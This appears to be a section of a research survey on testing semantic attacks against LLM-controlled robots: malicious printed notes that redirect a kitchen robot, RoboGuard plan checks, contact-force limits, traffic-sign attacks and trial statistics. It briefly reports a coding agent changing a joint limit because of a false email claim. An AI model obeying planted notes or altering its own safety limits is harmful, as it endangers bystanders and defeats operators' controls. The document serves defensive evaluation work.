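A simulator can easily predict success on ordinary tasks but misjudge the effect of a written note. If the real robot's camera can't resolve the print on the note but the simulated camera can, the simulator may overstate the note's effect. Fetching a mug requires no reading, so ordinary tasks don't reveal the problem. A simulator that blurs all text may understate the effect and still predict ordinary success almost perfectly. Agreement on ordinary tasks is evidence that the simulator gets shapes, positions and movements about right, but it is little evidence of how the robot will respond to a note.

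The results of *EnvTrap* don't support assuming that a simulator that matches real robots on safe tasks will also match them on traps. Across the three physically tested models, simulated and real rates correlate at 0.78 for safe tasks but −0.43 for traps. Across the seven kinds of trap, the correlation is −0.58, so the traps that looked worst in simulation tended to be less dangerous on the real robots. Three models and seven kinds of trap are too few to establish a negative relationship, but a tester who had validated the simulator on the safe tasks would have had no warning of the mismatch on traps.

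For semantic attacks, part of the missing check is easy to do and doesn't require a robot to move. A tester can print a sample of malicious and harmless notes, photograph them from where the robot's camera would be, and compare the model's answers to the photographs with its answers to simulated images of the same scenes. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of test as a step between simulators and full robot tests, to find out whether an attack still works with realistic sensing. Li and Chen came fairly close by using virtual and real offices, but a direct check would need a virtual copy of the same real office.

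### Learned simulators

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, often as video, given the current scene and the robot's action. Researchers can use one as a simulator by feeding the predicted images back to the model that controls the robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind did this with its video model Veo to compare robot models and look for unsafe behaviour. This avoids much of the work of building each scene by hand, and the images can look more like those from a real camera.

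For attack tests, a world model must also keep the words on a note legible and unchanged as the camera moves, and it must predict the accident. If it fails to predict a falling object, the test will count the attack as harmless. *EnvTrap* tested two world models, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero, and found that they had limited ability to anticipate hazardous consequences. People who saw 30 of the scenes recognised the hazards with 95.7% balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on dangerous and safe scenes). This gives some reason for concern, but the models were controlling robots, so the result doesn't show how well they or Veo would perform as simulators.

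The note might also mislead the evaluator. Liu and colleagues warn that a safety monitor may share the weaknesses of the planner it checks if both use the same family of models. The same could be true of a learned simulator or a model that scores the results. Li and Chen reduced this risk by using one model while developing an attack and another to judge it. That protects against an attack tuned to one judge, but not against a weakness both models share.

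### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A tester doesn't have to choose between a thousand simulated trials and 50 real ones. If the 50 real trials repeat scenes that also exist in the simulator, the differences between the paired results can correct the large simulated sample:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}S_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-S_i).$$

Here *N* is the number of simulated trials, *n* is the number of pairs, and each *S* or *R* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose a note succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In the 50 scenes the tester also builds physically, it succeeds 31 times in simulation (62%) and 19 times on the robot (38%). The corrected estimate is 60% minus the 24-point gap, or 36%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applied this approach to robot arms, using a statistical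 method called prediction-powered inference.

The correction works even if the simulator is badly biased, but its benefit depends on whether simulated and real results agree scene by scene. If all 19 real successes occur in scenes where the attack also succeeded in simulation, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 61 real trials alone, a useful but modest gain. If the two sets of results are unrelated, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 24 real trials, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

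The pairs must also come from attack trials. In the four-model example, a tester using pairs from ordinary errands would subtract 30 points from model A's simulated attack success rate, which is actually 50 points too high. The tester would also subtract 20 points from model C's rate, which is already correct.

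## What stands between a hijacked decision and physical harm?

Suppose the mug on the kitchen counter is full of hot coffee, and a colleague is rinsing a plate at the sink. The robot has followed the note, so it now plans to take the mug to the sink instead of the requester's desk. Nobody has been harmed yet, because the robot still has to carry out the plan. Several barriers can interrupt it, most of which engineers built for ordinary faults.

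These barriers matter more than they used to. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, explain that robots in living spaces used to be safe because their motors were slow and weak, engineers programmed their movements in detail, and their tasks were simple. A robot that plans its own errands keeps only the protection of slow, weak motors.

### Seven barriers on the way to the sink

A plan check compares the plan with a set of rules before the robot moves. A check for dangerous actions would probably let the robot take a mug to the sink, because that is an ordinary errand, but a check against the user's request would catch that the sink is the wrong destination. Feng and colleagues add that a check on text alone can't establish whether a movement stays within the limits of the robot's body and surroundings. Checking one step at a time isn't enough either, because steps that are safe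 individually can be dangerous in combination, as Ma and colleagues point out. For example, the robot might put the hot mug on the edge of the sink and then knock it over by opening the cupboard beside it.

Motion-planning software then works out a path for the base and the arm. It rejects destinations the arm can't reach, which is one reason many of the changed plans failed in the simulations by Liu, Wang and colleagues. But a sink within reach would pass this check. A robot with a VLA model may not have a separate motion planner at all.

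Collision avoidance uses sensors to slow, stop or divert the robot when something is in its way. It should protect the colleague whatever the reason for the robot's trip, so it can work even against attacks that nobody anticipated. It fails if the sensors miss her. Suppose the plan check and the collision avoidance each miss her 10% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss her 1% of the time, but if they rely on the same camera and detection software, both could miss her as much as 10% of the time.

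Speed and force limits restrict how hard a robot arm can hit someone, provided the hijacked model can't change them. In Sun and Zhang's example, a coding agent changed how far a joint was allowed to rotate because of a false claim in an email. If an agent can change the speed limit in the same way, the limit offers little protection.

A protective stop starts automatically when a sensor detects a person too close or an unexpected force. An emergency stop usually requires someone to press a button. A person may need about a second to react, and in that time an arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre, so the button is more useful against crushing or a second blow than against the first contact. Stopping can also be dangerous, since coffee can slosh out of the mug and a two-legged robot may fall when it loses power.

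The last barrier is a person who notices that something is wrong. The requester might see the robot turn the wrong way and call it back. The colleague at the sink is less likely to react, because she doesn't know where the mug was supposed to go, and a robot bringing a mug to a sink looks normal.

An injury requires the plan to change and every relevant barrier to fail:

$$\Pr(\text{injury}) = \Pr(\text{plan changes}) \times \prod_i \Pr(\text{barrier } i \text{ fails} \mid \text{plan changed, earlier barriers failed}).$$

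The condition after the vertical bar matters because a tester who measures each barrier's failure rate separately and multiplies the rates will underestimate the danger if the barriers share a weakness, such as the camera in the example.

### RoboGuard: a plan check on a real robot

The plan check is the best-measured of these barriers. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a plan check called RoboGuard and tests it on the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled ground vehicle, with GPT-4o as the planner. The attacks were jailbreaks in the user's instruction, not notes in the scene.

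RoboGuard starts with general rules from the robot's designer. In the main tests, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, which never receives the user's instruction, applies the rules to the robot's current map of places and objects. It writes its conclusions as constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen. If the map shows a hazard in region 1, the constraint might be

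$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 1}),$$

which means "at all times, do not go to region 1". An ordinary program then compares the plan with all the constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints. But a language model writes those constraints, so a plan can satisfy them and still be unsafe. The failures in their tests came from missing or unsuitable constraints, for instance in scenes where the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

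| Test | Attack success without RoboGuard | Attack success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated maps, attack prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulated maps, attacker sees RoboGuard's decisions | Not tested | 2.5% |
| Simulated maps, attacker also sees its constraints and map | Not tested | 5.2% |
| Real robot, attack prepared in advance | 100% | 0% |

The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks in the physical test, with and without RoboGuard. The small rise from 2.3% to 5.2% is encouraging because attackers who knew a good deal about the defence gained little from that knowledge.

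The perfect result on the physical robot needs some caution because it covers only 35 harmful requests, five wordings each of seven kinds of behaviour. Even if all 35 had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the real robot's better result to the harder scenes in their simulations. Those simulations varied the robot's map but did not simulate its body, so they provide little evidence about movement.

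The 100% without RoboGuard is the rate of successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure physical harm either. The planner could only send the robot somewhere, have it look at things, or ask and answer questions. The seven behaviours included knocking a shelf onto someone, but the Jackal had no command for pushing anything.

Harmless tasks such as counting chairs or looking for a lost computer are also a fairly easy test of whether RoboGuard interferes with useful work. A rule that kept the robot away from people would barely affect these tasks, but it would prevent the kitchen robot from handing anyone a mug. A test with handovers would give a better idea of how much RoboGuard interferes.

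Notes in the scene could be harder to defend against. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly corrupted one would cause safety failures. The second model is shielded from the user's instruction but not from the map, and an image model can add information to that map when the Jackal inspects an object. A printed note might therefore reach both the planner and its guard, though nobody tested this on the Jackal. In Yeke and colleagues' benchmark, RoboGuard made no difference to the most effective jailbreak, which is another reason not to rely on the 2.3%.

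RoboGuard also works at the level of plans. Each check requires a query to a language model, so RoboGuard can't replace a sensor that reacts when someone steps in front of the arm. The RoboGuard paper acknowledges that temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on the robot's dynamics, such as its speed.

### Which barriers do attack tests include?

Beyond the plan check, the evidence thins out quickly.

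| Barrier | Covered in the studies described so far | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan check | Ravichandran and colleagues on a real robot, Yeke and colleagues on images, a second query in the printed-note study | A moving robot that reads a malicious note |
| Motion planning | Simulators that reject impossible steps, navigation software on the Jackal | How often this barrier alone stops an attack |
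| Collision avoidance | Possibly active on some of the real robots | Results with it switched on and off |
| Speed and force limits | No reported results | Contact forces and pressures |
| Protective stop | No reported results | How often it starts, and whether it starts in time |
| Emergency stop | No reported results | Time from the first wrong movement to the stop |
| A person who notices | No reported results | Whether an uninformed bystander reacts |

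The missing barriers affect some attack goals more than others. If the attacker only wants the mug in the sink, the attack succeeds even when the robot moves slowly and gently, so a force limit won't prevent it.

*EnvTrap* provides perhaps the closest evidence on a later barrier. Its defence blocked individual actions rather than plans, but its traps involved no notes.

### How hard may a robot touch someone?

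Industrial safety engineers have a way to quantify the harm from contact. ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, describes four ways of working together:

- The robot stops whenever a person enters its workspace.
- The person guides the robot by hand.
- Sensors monitor the distance between them, and the robot slows down as the person approaches.
- The robot may touch the person, but only within limits on force and pressure.

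The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated these contact limits into its second part, which covers complete robot applications. The limits apply to industrial workplaces, so they can serve only as guidance in an office kitchen.

The limits differ between parts of the body and are meant to keep contact around the threshold of pain, well below serious injury. For hands and fingers, the 2016 text allows 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, if the robot clamps the hand against something, and twice that for a brief bump if the hand can recoil. The chest has the same force limits. Designers are supposed to prevent contact with the head, including the face, wherever they reasonably can.

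A designer can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the body's soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the energy of the collision is in the spring:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\, v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

Here *v* is the speed of the robot relative to the body part, *F* is the contact force and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass $\mu$ depends on the effective mass of the body part, $m_H$, and that of the robot, $m_R$:

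$$\mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}, \qquad m_R = \frac{M}{2}+m_L,$$

where *M* is the mass of the arm's moving parts and $m_L$ is the mass of the gripper and its load.

Suppose the kitchen arm has 10 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 1-kilogram load, including the gripper and the mug, which gives it an effective mass of 6 kilograms. These masses are invented, but the values for the human body come from ISO/TS 15066.

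| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible force in a brief bump | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Combined mass | 0.55 kg | 5.2 kg |
| Permissible relative speed | 1.4 m/s | 0.78 m/s |

The chest is softer than the hand, but its speed limit is lower because the chest doesn't move out of the way as easily. Both limits refer to relative speed, so if the colleague moves her hand towards the robot arm at 0.5 metres per second, the arm may move at only 0.9. A small contact area reduces the permissible speed further. If the narrow rim of the mug reaches the pressure limit at half the permissible force, the permissible speed is halved too. The formula doesn't cover a hand trapped against the counter, where the motors can keep pushing after the first impact.

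To check the result, a tester can run the arm into an instrument with a spring of about the right stiffness, a soft pad in place of skin, a force sensor and a pressure-sensitive film. The readings show whether a contact exceeds the limits, so the test doesn't need a human subject.

At half a metre per second, the arm in this example would stay within the force limit for both the hand and the chest, whether it went to the sink because of the user's request or because of the note. A speed limit outside the model's control is therefore a useful protection against bruising.

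Attack studies can also use safety criteria that don't require a force sensor. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues derived three such criteria from ISO/TS 15066: a minimum distance from people when the robot has a dangerous tool, maximum speeds for the arm and the objects it moves, and a ban on contact with certain objects. Their attacks on two models that control robot movement caused violations in 52%, 67% and 50% of cases, respectively. The attacks altered pixels, so they weren't semantic. A violation is much closer to physical danger than a changed plan is, but a robot holding a knife can come too close to someone without cutting them.

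### Harm without a hard contact

The mug of coffee can cause serious harm even if the robot stays within the contact limits. A gentle bump may spill the coffee over the colleague's hand, and the formula doesn't account for temperature. Reducing the robot's speed helps somewhat, but a sudden protective stop could also cause a spill.

Sharp tools concentrate force on a very small area, so a knife can cut at forces that would be harmless from a padded gripper. This is why *ANNIE* applies its distance criterion to dangerous tools. Keeping a knife away from people is more sensible than setting an acceptable speed for contact.

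A robot parked in front of an emergency exit endangers people without exerting force on them. Pressing the emergency stop could make matters worse by leaving a heavy machine there with its brakes on. A plan check is better suited to this danger. Ravichandran and colleagues included blocked exits among their seven behaviours. In an additional simulation of a disaster-response robot, they gave RoboGuard a rule against obstructing first responders, and attack success across blocked exits and forbidden areas fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

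A wrong medicine is even harder to catch. The robot could carry it at a safe speed, avoid every obstacle and hand it over without any sensor on the arm registering a problem. The patient might then be the only remaining safeguard. To prevent this, the robot would need to compare the label with the prescription, which means reading text in the scene.

Most failed errands hurt nobody, so Huang, Wang and colleagues are right to object to counting every stall as a safety violation. But a stall can be harmful on some errands, such as bringing someone a walker, a task in Steinberg and Gal's tests.

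### What happened with cars

Research on automated driving has the longest record of studying how a fooled component can lead to dangerous behavior by the whole machine. Most of these attacks changed the appearance of a sign or another object to confuse an image detector, so they were adversarial patches rather than semantic attacks. Much of the work is also old, but it traced errors further from the fooled component toward the vehicle's movement than most robot studies have.

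Early results seemed to conflict. According to Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, researchers saw no need to worry about such attacks on object detection in autonomous vehicles in a 2017 paper, but two papers demonstrated physical attacks the following year. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

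Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers and found that only 25.4% of the evaluations covered the whole vehicle's behaviour. (They use "semantic" to mean that an attack has a meaningful effect on the vehicle, not that it works through language.) For attacks on object detection by camera, the share was 7.4%, compared with 100% for attacks in drone research. Cost is an obvious reason, since they put the price of a suitable test vehicle at $250,000. They also cite an estimate that fooling the object detector 98% of the time might not be enough to affect the software that tracks objects from one image to the next.

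A year later, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this gap with altered stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They filmed printed roadside signs along a car's line of approach, from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then made a simulated car miss its stop sign at the same rates, with tracking, planning and control software running. Against the detectors alone, the five combinations of attack and detector had an average success rate of about 45%, and the best reached 71.2%. But the simulated car never drove past the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with ten runs per setting.

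The tracker was the main reason. It keeps a sign in memory for a while after the detector last found it, so missing the sign in a few images doesn't matter. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. In one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away, which was more than enough to keep it in memory until the car had to brake.

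The attack also accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the 71.2%. That figure is the average over nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres that detector couldn't find an unaltered sign either. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives a "success rate" of about 66%.

However, the lack of effect on the car did not guarantee that it was safe. Wang and colleagues redesigned three of the attacks to account for the car's braking and tracking.

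| Detector | Component success, original | Component success, redesigned | Stop-sign violations, original | Stop-sign violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% to 100%, depending on speed |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 0% to 100%, depending on speed |

The component rates rose by only 17 to 21 points, but at some speeds violations went from occurring in no runs to occurring in nearly all of them. A redesigned attack with a component rate of 62.3% could cause a violation in every run at 35 miles per hour, while an older attack with a rate of 71.2% had caused none. Component rates are therefore unreliable even for ranking attacks.

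The rest of the system also did not always correct the errors from an attack designed without taking it into account. In simulated tests of an earlier attack, which used a printed T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian, collisions occurred in an average of 47% of runs before any redesign. The published comparison gives no results for an ordinary T-shirt, so it is unclear how many of those collisions the attack caused.

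### Real cars that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested altered traffic signs on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They developed the signs using publicly available detectors, then drove the cars past them to see whether the alterations stopped the cars from recognising a stop sign or a speed limit. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each.

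Two combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car model, worked in all three runs. The other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The researchers found a possible explanation when they showed a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it. Three of the four cars still remembered it a minute later and forgot it only after driving past the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car might detect it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once. If the car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign and an attack works on each with probability *p*, then

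$$\Pr(\text{hide a real sign}) = p^n, \qquad \Pr(\text{plant a false sign}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* = 50% and *n* = 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and planting about 97%.

Memory can't explain the whole result, though. The one car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks, and the two successful attacks were both on a car that had it. Perhaps the signs didn't transfer well from the public detectors to the cars' own software.

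Even in this test, Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not by how the car moved. They drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. That was a sensible precaution, but the attacks might have done better at normal speed, because the car would have had less time to detect the sign.

The kitchen robot can't be expected to benefit in the same way. A note that adds a false instruction is more like a planted sign than a hidden one, so a robot that stores what it has read could keep following the note after seeing it once. The tracker in the simulated car also worked because the detector made errors in some images but not others. A planner that accepts the note as a real instruction may make the same mistake each time the robot looks, so averaging over several looks won't help much.

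### Why a low rate can still matter

An attack that rarely hurts anyone can still be a serious risk if robots meet it often enough or the injury is severe enough. A simple estimate is

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times S,$$

where *N* is the number of encounters with the attack, *p* is the chance that an encounter causes physical harm and *S* is the average severity of that harm. It is important to use the chance of harm for *p*. Using the rate of changed plans would assume that none of the barriers ever works.

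Suppose *p* is 2% and the robot meets the note 100 times. The expected number of injuries is two. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one injury is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

Independence is a strong assumption. The 2% might be an average over kitchens that differ a lot, for example because the note is legible in only some of them. These invented cases all have the same average rate.

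| How the 2% arises | Chance of at least one injury in 100 encounters in one kitchen |
|---|---|
| Every encounter in every kitchen has a 2% chance | 87% |
| Half of the kitchens have a 4% chance, the others none | 49% |
| One kitchen in 50 has a 100% chance, the others none | 2% |

The tests on commercial cars look more like the last row than the first. Each combination of car, sign and attack worked in either all three runs or none, so none of them had a 6.67% success rate. If a driver passes the same altered sign every day, the attack may well work every time or never, so compounding 6.67% over a year would be misleading.

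The expected number of injuries is two in every row, so a manufacturer with robots in thousands of kitchens would face about the same total whichever row applies. The rows differ in who gets hurt. In the last row, all the injuries happen in a few kitchens, and an owner who has had 50 uneventful encounters with the note is probably safe from it.

Encounters can also affect each other. After the first scalded hand, someone in the office would presumably take the note down, preventing further injuries there. But an attacker who can watch the results may write a more effective note. If all the robots use the same hosted model, an update could make many of them vulnerable on the same day, and the injuries would cluster.

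An attack that succeeds less often can be the more serious one if it causes worse harm. Suppose one note leads a robot to soak a colleague's sleeve with cold water in 40% of encounters, and another leads it to scald someone in 2%, with each scald causing an average of ten days off work. Over 100 encounters, the first note produces 40 wet sleeves, and the second produces two scalds and 20 lost working days. Most people would fix the second problem first.

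Very small rates can matter for the same reason. If 1,000 robots each encounter such a note 100 times a year, a 0.01% chance of injury per encounter leads to about ten injuries a year. A laboratory that ran 100 trials would most likely see no injuries.

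## How many trials and which comparisons does a credible result need?

If a laboratory runs 100 trials with a malicious note and nobody gets hurt, the true injury rate could be as high as about 3% per encounter. For the same 1,000 robots, that means anywhere from zero to nearly 3,000 injuries a year. The laboratory would need more trials to narrow that range, and comparison trials without the note to measure the note's effect.

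### What ten trials can show

Suppose a note diverts the mug in 9 of 10 errands. The measured rate is 90%, but a note with a true rate of 70% would do at least that well in about 15% of such tests. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For *k* successes in *n* trials, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

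*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of automatically generated robot behaviour, lists the interval for each possible result of ten trials, including these five.

| Successes in 10 trials | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |

The simpler "plus or minus" margin found in many papers would give a range of 71% to 109% for nine successes in ten trials, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore recommends Wilson or exact intervals for rates near 0% or 100%. More trials narrow the margin, but slowly: *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the margin near a 50% success rate at about 30 percentage points for ten trials and 10 points for a hundred.

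When an attack never succeeds, the calculation is easier. The chance that *n* independent trials all fail is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives a one-sided upper limit:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 60 trials without a success, the true success rate could still be about 4.9%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with one. At five minutes per trial, including the time to put the mug back, 299 trials take about 25 hours. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a success, or about 250 hours, and few laboratories would spend that long testing one note.

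### Why 1,800 queries can be worth 198

These limits assume that the trials are independent. Asking a model the same question about the same photograph ten times mostly produces the same answer ten times, so the repeats add little information. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here *N* is the number of trials, *m* is the number in each group of similar trials, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are always the same.

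The printed-note study by Samarakoon and colleagues used 1,800 attack queries per model, in groups of ten identical queries. The study gives no value for *ρ*, but 0.9 is a plausible assumption because the researchers used the setting that varies the answers least. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, so the 1,800 queries are equivalent to about 198 independent ones. For Gemini's 29.4% attack success rate, the margin of error grows from about 2 percentage points to about 6.

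Samarakoon and colleagues repeated the queries to capture the variation that remains even at that setting. But repeating a query about one photograph can't show how the note would work in another.

Repeated trials are most misleading when no attack succeeds. If 60 trials without a success are really six photographs with ten identical answers each, the upper limit on the success rate is 39%, not 4.9%. The neutral-note control in the same study has a milder form of this problem, because its 0.0% rate comes from 90 queries per model but only nine different questions. Qwen3-VL followed the malicious notes in 5.0% of trials. If the neutral note had produced the same rate, nine independent questions would still have shown no success 63% of the time. Qwen3-VL's stated reasons for its answers are therefore better evidence than the control.

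Even 198 independent observations would describe only these 20 notes on this table. The notes came in four groups of five, and Gemini's rates for the groups ranged from 0% to 70%. If the 20 notes were a random sample of everything an attacker might write, the margin of error for Gemini's average would be at least 13 points, however often the researchers repeated each query. Testing more notes would reduce that margin. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, similarly says that a claim about unfamiliar objects should be judged by how many objects the robot handled, not how many times it tried.

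The results differed little across the three table layouts, which is mildly reassuring. But all three layouts used the same table and camera, so we can't infer from them what would happen in another room.

Trials on a moving robot can also be correlated, because they share an operator, a set-up or a half-empty battery. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark, a factory robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job depends on what earlier jobs left behind. The paper recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence.

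In the kitchen, spreading the errands over more mornings helps a good deal. If errands on the same morning have a *ρ* of only 0.1, a hundred errands over five mornings are worth about 34 independent ones, while a hundred over 20 mornings are worth about 71. Using 20 mornings also gives a better estimate of *ρ*. *HolidayFactory 1.0* cautions that corrections for grouped data can be unreliable when there are few groups.

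### Four comparisons

An attack success rate needs something to compare it with. These invented results for the kitchen robot show what each comparison adds.

| What is on the counter beside the mug | Mug ends up in the sink | Mug reaches the requester |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 4% | 88% |
| A harmless note | 5% | 87% |
| A malicious note | 45% | 38% |
| A colleague's outdated reminder about mugs | 30% | 55% |

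Without a note, the robot puts the mug in the sink 4% of the time by accident. The harmless note, the matched control, raises this only to 5%, so a piece of paper with writing on it has little effect by itself. The malicious wording therefore accounts for about 40 of the 45 percentage points. The printed-note study had a neutral note but no trials without a note, so it can't show whether the neutral note made the models worse at sorting.

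The clean success rate is 88% here. One measure in *EnvTrap*, the study of dangerous object layouts, counts an attack as successful only if the robot completes the safe version of the task without a hazard and then causes one in the trap version. This keeps ordinary accidents from counting as successful attacks, but it also gives a clumsy robot a lower attack success rate, so readers still need to see the clean rate separately.

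Attack studies rarely include the fourth comparison, which is with an ordinary fault that changes the robot's input about as much as the attack does. A printed note could be compared with an outdated reminder, a spoken attack with a misheard word, and a false message from a dishwashing robot with a true message that arrives an hour late. In the example, the outdated reminder raises misdelivery by 25 points without any attacker. This robot has a problem with how it treats written text in general, so a filter that looks only for malicious notes would help little.

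### Pairs, random order and scorers who don't know

In a fair comparison, only the note changes. The simplest way to do this is to run trials in pairs that start from the same scene, one with the malicious note and one with the harmless note. Suppose 50 pairs give these invented results.

| | Harmless note: mug in sink | Harmless note: mug elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious note: mug in sink** | 3 | 14 |
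| **Malicious note: mug elsewhere** | 2 | 31 |

The mug ends up in the sink in 34% of trials with the malicious note and 10% with the harmless one. Both notes led to the same result in 34 of the 50 pairs, so only the other 16 provide evidence of a difference. In 14 of those 16, the mug ended up in the sink only with the malicious note. If the wording made no difference, each of the 16 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

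Toyota Research Institute followed a similar procedure to compare policies, the models that choose a robot's actions, in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). For each starting scene, staff ran every policy once, in random order, before moving on to the next scene. They restored the scene by laying a picture of the original arrangement over the live camera image and moving the objects until the two matched. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which used the same kind of test, explains that mixing the order spreads slow changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention about equally over all the policies. If a tester ran every malicious note in the morning and every harmless one in the afternoon, they couldn't tell whether the notes or the change in sunlight caused a difference in the results.

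If a robot stores what it reads, the tester also has to erase its memory between the trial with the malicious note and the control trial. Otherwise, if the malicious note comes first, the robot's memory of it can affect the control trial.

The people who run the trials also shouldn't know which condition they are running. An operator who expects the attack to work may stop the robot a moment later, or let that expectation affect how they score an ambiguous result, such as a mug on the rim of the sink. Blinding is easy when the comparison is between policies. In *Being-H0.5* (2026), a server chose the policy and hid its identity from the operator. A malicious note is harder to conceal because anyone near it can read it. One person could put up the note and start the robot, and another could score photographs of the sink and the desk with the note out of frame.

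Scorers make mistakes even when they have no reason to favour a result. At Toyota, other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the recorded result in 2.31% of them. Errors that rare hardly matter when comparing rates of 34% and 10%. But if scorers wrongly recorded a success in 2.31% of trials with an attack that never works, they would report about seven successes in 299 trials, and the laboratory couldn't show that the rate was below 1%. Claims about rare events need an exact scoring rule and a second check of every recorded success. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) had one person score all the trials of a given task. This keeps the scoring consistent, but nobody will notice if that person misunderstands the rule.

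Paired trials also let laboratories share the work. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared robot policies on the same type of arm. They chose their own tasks and scenes, and a central server assigned them two policies without revealing which ones. Only the two trials within a pair had to start from matching scenes, so the universities didn't have to recreate each other's scenes. The project collected 612 comparisons and 4,284 trials of seven policies.

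About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, which was more accurate than the one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. This result somewhat favors RoboArena, because the reference ranking came from the same tasks and scenes as its own comparisons. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also criticises the project for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

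For attack tests, each laboratory could put the same two notes in its own kitchen. The pooled results would cover far more rooms than one laboratory could build, but they would be less useful for explaining why an attack fails in some of them. Atreya and colleagues concede that their design makes it hard to vary a single condition, such as the camera angle.

Researchers should withhold some scenes from the attacker until the final test, as CHAI did. *EnvTrap* similarly held back 20% of its layout templates to test its defence. A held-out scene can serve this purpose only once, because a researcher who changes the note after seeing the result has started to tune it to that scene.

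### How many trials are enough to see a difference?

Most robot studies are too small to detect modest differences. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for VLA models on real robots, reviewed 13 papers on such models and found that the papers typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found the same range in research on robot hands. Toyota's study was unusually large, with 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition. An attack study with ten physical trials is therefore normal for robotics, but it is still too small to detect modest differences reliably.

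The number required depends mainly on the size of the difference. To distinguish a rate $p_1$ from a rate $p_0$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

independent trials, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates.

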